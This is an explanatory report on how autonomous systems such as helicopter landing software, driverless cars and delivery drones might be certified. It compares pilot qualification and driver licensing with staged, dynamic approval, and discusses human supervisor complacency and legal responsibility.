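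The candidate then faces an oral board. Costello observed three of them. A typical board lasted two hours, and most of its members far outranked the candidate, which was meant to put him under stress. A junior officer asked him to recall facts, such as oil pressure limits. The senior members described situations and asked what he would do. One squadron commander liked to pose a problem with no right answer, about a crew that has to fly a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery.

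The commanding officer makes the final decision and is not bound by the candidate's hours or the board's judgement. Costello and Xu call this a trust process. Almost any pilot can complete a simple mission that goes to plan, so the commander has to judge how the candidate will behave when something goes wrong.

This process has weaknesses that would be obvious to an engineer. The boards differ from squadron to squadron, and squadron leadership changes about every 15 months. Costello gives no figures for how often commanders misjudge a pilot, but he mentions several fatal accidents over 15 years in which naval aviators' decisions led to failed landings. A machine therefore has to match a fallible standard that nobody has measured well.

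### Two kinds of approval in one product

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between certifying a tool and certifying a person in a position of responsibility. A tool's certificate confirms that the tool works within stated limits if properly maintained, and that the manufacturer has dealt with the foreseeable risks. A person has to show understanding as well as skill, sometimes repeatedly over a career.

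In the Navy, NAVAIR clears the helicopter on engineering evidence, and a commanding officer separately qualifies the pilot. American road law has the same division. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), federal rules cover the safety of the vehicle while the states license the driver, and a self-driving car combines the two. Software that chooses a helicopter's landing spot likewise combines aircraft and pilot. An engineer can test how accurately the software measures a slope, but someone also has to ask what a commanding officer asks about a pilot, which is whether it would choose sensibly in a situation nobody planned for.

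It isn't obvious which of the two approaches should apply. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that software standards usually suit AI better than operator standards, even when the AI does an operator's job, because operator standards assume a human. It also points out that human operators vary, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way, but nobody could afford to test each one in depth. If a hundred helicopters run identical software, engineers can test that one program far more thoroughly than they could test any pilot, but any flaw they miss will be in all hundred aircraft.

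Costello asked the leaders of two helicopter squadrons about the idea of certifying a machine. They thought a program could carry out simple tasks, but doubted that it could perform like a qualified commander in unplanned situations. They were also glad that they would not have to make the decision.

Authorities have already let a machine do one of a pilot's tasks under narrow conditions. Pilots in uncontrolled airspace must watch for and avoid other aircraft, which is difficult when the pilot is not on board. At the Marine air station at Cherry Point, two types of uncrewed aircraft, the Blackjack and the Shadow, had to cross such airspace to reach a restricted area. A ground system monitored the traffic and gave a "go" or "no go" for launch. The FAA accepted this in place of a pilot's lookout, but only for that short flight. As of May 2018, Costello knew of no other such case.

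### Proposals to license machines

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed proposal. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned it from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the US government. It starts from the driver's licence, which permits certain activities under certain conditions, with a separate licence needed for a bus or a motorcycle. The authority issues a licence when it has enough confidence in the holder for that purpose, even though the holder may still make mistakes.

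A machine's licence would specify the missions it may carry out, the environments it may work in and how people will use it. The developer would support each part with a dependability case, which extends the safety case to other qualities, such as security and effectiveness. The evidence could include proofs, tests and the track records of similar systems and of the developer.

Testers would also need a standard for good behaviour that does not come from the system itself. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle and compare it to an answer key, a grader and a score. The oracle does not have to specify the best action in advance. Choosing a good route across rough ground may be hard, but seeing that a vehicle has got stuck is easy. For a helicopter landing, the oracle might score the distance to the nearest person, the slope under the skids and the time the Marines waited for their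 supplies.

The main example is an uncrewed aircraft that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes it off its path and makes its estimate of its own speed less accurate, so trees and power poles become more dangerous. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. Later licences could allow stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and a general licence would come last. Good records in strong wind over flat ground and in calm air among trees would not by themselves justify flying among trees in strong wind.

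Licensing would continue after the aircraft entered service. Operators would send back data to support wider permissions. An updated system would need retesting on behaviour that the old version had already passed, and a system that learned in service would need regular re-licensing. If a monitor detected the system's decisions drifting from the standard, the authority could recall the system.

Tate and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods were not good enough to support fielding systems that can learn, and that nobody had a practical way to turn ordinary written requirements into automatic tests. In a later summary, *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) still thought the usual sequence of tests was inadequate, because a system's dependability rests on how it makes decisions, and that may change after fielding.

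#### A driving test for cars

Work on driverless cars has produced a simpler version of the idea. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, has studied how to adapt human examinations for machines. Most driving tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules, and skill at the wheel, according to a University of Michigan report, UMTRI (2015).

The eyesight test may need the most change. A person who can read a number plate at the required distance can also recognise a cyclist, but a network fed by a camera with perfect resolution may be unable to. Duke Today (2018) reported Cummings's complaint that developers tested driverless cars' computer systems too little, and that the cars' sensors still could not reliably identify other road users. She had also testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that the cars of the time could not follow a traffic policeman's gestures. Driverless cars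 have improved a great deal since then, but these criticisms suggest that a machine's examination should cover abilities that a person's can leave out.

Henry Liu, a transport engineer at the University of Michigan, proposed a basic driver's test for autonomous vehicles in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that any company confident enough to deploy its cars widely should find such a test easy. Liu noted that Europe and China already put these vehicles through third-party tests, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves.

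Another argument for a driving test is that it is familiar. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines may build trust better than technical checklists. They may well be right, but trust is useful only if it is warranted. A passenger who hears that a car has passed a driving test may assume that it has all the other abilities of a person who passed one.

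### Why a short test works for people

That assumption is the main weakness of licensing machines the way we license people. Fisher and colleagues point out that human licensing relies on abilities that nobody tests. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, or that a picture of a stop sign on the side of a van is not a stop sign. She can assume the candidate knows these things because nearly every adult does.

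A calculation shows how much the examiner takes for granted. Suppose a pilot flies all 36 hours of the landing syllabus without a dangerous mistake. By the 3/*t* rule, those hours alone support only the claim that he makes fewer than one such mistake every 12 hours:

*3/36 ≈ 0.083 per hour*

No commander would accept a pilot that dangerous, and nobody believes the pilot is that dangerous. The commander trusts the pilot mostly because of what he knows about people in general and about this one, including that the pilot wants to get home alive.

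An officer lacks the background knowledge about a machine that he has about a human pilot. An officer who had seen only TALOS's 33 successful landings in Virginia could not have guessed that it would treat the Marines' sandbag markers in California as obstacles, because a person who could land that well would have understood the markers.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a machine's examination doesn't have to be short. Long examinations tire human candidates and cost money, but a developer can run copies of the same program through thousands of examinations at once. That helps, although most of those examinations would take place in a simulator, which contains only the unusual events its builders thought to include.

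They can also list the abilities that a human test takes for granted and examine each one directly. Fisher and colleagues recommend something like this and note that a machine may need a different test for the same ability. This is hard because people rarely notice what they take for granted until a machine gets it wrong.

Liu's proposal makes sense if the test is treated more modestly, as a minimum requirement. If a car cannot turn safely across traffic in front of an examiner, it should not be on the road, whatever its developer's records show. Failing would be useful evidence that the car was unsafe, although passing would not show that it was safe.

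The most convincing reply is to limit the licence. A helicopter that may land only by day on cleared, marked ground needs less of a pilot's general knowledge than one that may land anywhere. The authority can then allow it to land in more conditions as it gathers evidence about each. This is enough to justify a limited licence, but not the general trust that a commanding officer gives a pilot, which covers situations nobody has listed.

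#### Practice means something different for a machine

Graduated licences for young drivers rest partly on the idea that people improve with practice. *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* summarises the view of Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, who wrote the Michigan report, that self-driving vehicles would not benefit from a gradual introduction in the way that people do. A network with frozen weights does not improve as it completes more landings.

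The two researchers still saw a use for restricted permission. Fortune (2015) compared their proposal to a learner's permit that would apply until a vehicle could pass a test for all driving situations. For a frozen system, the early stages are useful because the developer and the authority learn about it. If nobody collects and studies the data, a year of restricted service adds very little.

### Dynamic certification

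Two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, David Danks and Alex John London, suggested drug approval as a better model than the driving test. According to Rea's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, they argued in 2017 that existing safety rules were not ready for autonomous vehicles and that regulators should approve the vehicles in phases. A new drug goes first to a few people under close observation, then to larger groups, and doctors continue to report side effects after it goes on sale.

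Danks later helped develop the idea in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that an authority should approve pairs of uses and contexts and keep revising the list. "Deliver parcels in this suburb" would be one pair, and "deliver parcels in the city centre" another. Developers would combine testing with a mathematical model of the system and change the model whenever the tests contradicted it.

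They start by describing four things: the system's parts, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it must tolerate. These descriptions and the design can all change as evidence comes in. They say that under ordinary certification, most testing comes after the design has settled, when changes are expensive.

#### The stages for a delivery drone

In their example, a drone delivers parcels while a robot makes deliveries on the ground. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it has to land where it is, which could be on top of the robot.

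**Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. The designers model the area as a grid of road junctions. At each step the drone loses its connection with probability *p₁* and, once on the ground, regains it with probability *p₂*. A program searches for the flying policy with the best chance of delivering the parcel without landing on the robot. When the designers assumed the two probabilities were equal, the best policy succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. No operator would accept a 7 per cent failure rate, but the designers can use the model to learn which factors matter before anyone builds the drone.

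In **transitional testing**, engineers fly the drone somewhere with little public traffic, such as a large industrial estate, or connect its real hardware to a detailed simulation. They look for difficult conditions to find out where the drone stops working. If they find that it loses its connection easily but takes a long time to regain it, the two probabilities are not equal, and the designers have to return to the first stage and recalculate.

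The result might be a rule that the drone may fly only where *p₁* is at most 0.15. Suburbs might meet this limit, but city centres, with their concrete and steel, might not. The designers could fit a better radio, or the city could add transmitters. The designers could also program the drone to land only on flat roofs, where there are no robots. The drone might then wait on a roof for a long time, so they would have to add the battery to the model.

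**Confirmatory testing** is supervised service with real customers, limited to the approved uses and contexts. It should also reveal cases where the drone works as designed but does something people don't want. For example, it might leave parcels in the middle of a driveway because its designers counted any delivery within ten metres as a success. Supervision decreases as evidence builds up.

#### What would trigger a step back

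Some triggers follow from the model. If new buildings in the suburb raised *p₁* from 0.04 to 0.18, the drone would no longer meet its limit there, and the authority should withdraw that pair even if nobody had been hurt. A change of software, a new kind of robot on the ground or an incident that has zero probability in the model should also send the developers back to an earlier stage.

Accident counts are harder to use, because a safe system can have bad luck. Suppose the approval assumes one near miss in 1,000 deliveries. If that figure is right, the chances for the next 500 deliveries are:

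| Near misses in 500 deliveries | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39 per cent |
| At least 2 | 9 per cent |
| At least 3 | 1.4 per cent |

An authority that returned a machine to an earlier stage after one near miss would often do so for no good reason. Three near misses would be strong evidence that the approved rate was wrong. It makes sense to count near misses because nobody should wait for a third serious injury. The authority should also decide in advance how many near misses will trigger the move, because a company with customers waiting will explain each incident away.

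#### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Bakirtzis and colleagues treat the procedures for drugs as proof that staged approval can work, but say that regulators could not simply copy them. The chemical in an approved drug stays the same, while a developer may change a car's software every month. People who join a drug trial also agree to the risk, but pedestrians do not agree to be part of a driverless car's test, which is a good reason for the early stages to be stricter than they would be if only volunteers were at risk.

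The proposal is also largely untested. The drone is a simplified model, and Bakirtzis and colleagues have not taken a real aircraft through all three stages. They still have a strong argument for an approval that can change, because people will learn unexpected things about any autonomous system after it enters service, and a fixed approval makes less use of that knowledge.

### Where authorities already approve in stages

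Road vehicles are ahead of aircraft here. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant attention from the driver. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amendment raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes from January 2023. The driver has to take over when alerted, and the car is designed to stop safely if he doesn't. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026, but such regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption.

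The EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 and initially limited each manufacturer to small numbers of each type. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026, under permits for named areas and limited periods, and to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

The US Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which first flew in August and October 2025 respectively, are prototypes of uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones. The Department of Defense's airworthiness policy applies to them as it does to the Navy's aircraft, and permission to test them is likewise not approval for squadron service. The Pentagon has separate rules on autonomy in weapons.

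| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | National approval authority | Safety documents, an audit of the manufacturer's processes, track and road tests | Manufacturer monitors its cars and reports critical incidents |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | National approval authority | Similar documents and audits, with simulation and physical tests | Manufacturer reports incidents and performance |
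| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Transport secretary | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Government can investigate, fine, and suspend or withdraw approval |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Air Force airworthiness authority, with an appropriate official accepting the remaining risk | Airworthiness criteria, analysis and tests | New assessment when the configuration changes |

The last row describes the general rules. The Air Force does not appear to have published the detailed evidence for either aircraft, so outsiders cannot tell how its experts assessed the autonomous functions or what would make them withdraw a permission.

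California has the clearest example of a company being sent back to an earlier stage. The state issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and public service. In October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the car's safety. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, which put it back at the first stage. The case also shows that staged approval depends on honest reports from the company, since it usually holds most of the data.

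### The human supervisor as the first stage

Nearly all these schemes begin with a human supervisor who can take over. The supervisor can prevent an accident while the developers are still finding faults, as the safety pilot did when TALOS flew towards trees. But supervisors are most useful when the system performs badly enough to keep them alert.

In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated system while they did other tasks in a flight simulation. When the system's reliability was constant, the volunteers came to rely on it and missed far more of its failures than when its reliability varied. The volunteers were students rather than qualified pilots, but JATR's review of the 737 MAX found that real crews respond more slowly to malfunctions than designers assume.

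An invented example shows what this can do to a staged approval. The first version of a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and an alert supervisor catches 95 per cent of them. The second version makes one error in 10,000 hours, but the supervisor has grown bored and catches only half:

| Version | Hours between errors | Errors the supervisor misses | Hours between missed errors |
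|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 5 per cent | 20,000 |
| Second | 10,000 | 50 per cent | 20,000 |

The software is ten times better, yet the person and the machine together are no safer. A supervisor who worked 1,000 hours a year would see an error from the second version about once every ten years, which gives him almost no practice.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The human supervisor in the car had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, and the board criticised the company for doing too little to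 check on its supervisors and guard against complacency.

An authority should therefore require separate evidence that supervision works. It could require the developer to insert harmless false faults and record how quickly supervisors respond. It could also limit shift length or track where supervisors look. If supervisors miss a third of the false faults, the authority should not count on them to catch real ones. The same results would help it decide when removing the supervisor would reduce safety only slightly, which might happen sooner than people expect.

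### Who is responsible without a pilot

Removing the supervisor also removes the person the law and the Navy usually hold responsible. Costello writes that the pilot is ultimately responsible for the aircraft, and that technical papers on learning systems seldom discuss who takes over that responsibility. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) considers a harder case, in which a person and a machine share a task. After an accident, it may not be clear which of them was at fault, for example if the machine gave the person late or wrong information. The same work also asks whether protecting manufacturers from liability would weaken the pressure on them to build safe vehicles.

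The Tempe crash shows how blame can fall on the person supervising the machine. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had failed at a job that Uber designed, and decades of research had shown that people are bad at supervising automation.

British law is clearer about who is responsible for self-driving cars. Each approved vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, that answers for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has other duties, such as dealing with breakdowns. This puts responsibility on the organisations that can change the software or take the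 cars off the road.

The Navy could divide responsibility in a similar way. The developer would answer for the accuracy of the evidence, the technical area experts for their assessment of it, and the commanding officer for using the helicopter within its limits. Suppose they all do their jobs properly and the helicopter still lands on someone, in a situation none of them had foreseen. The senior official who accepted the remaining risk can fairly answer for what the experts described to him, but if they could not say what the machine might do, it is much less clear what he accepted.
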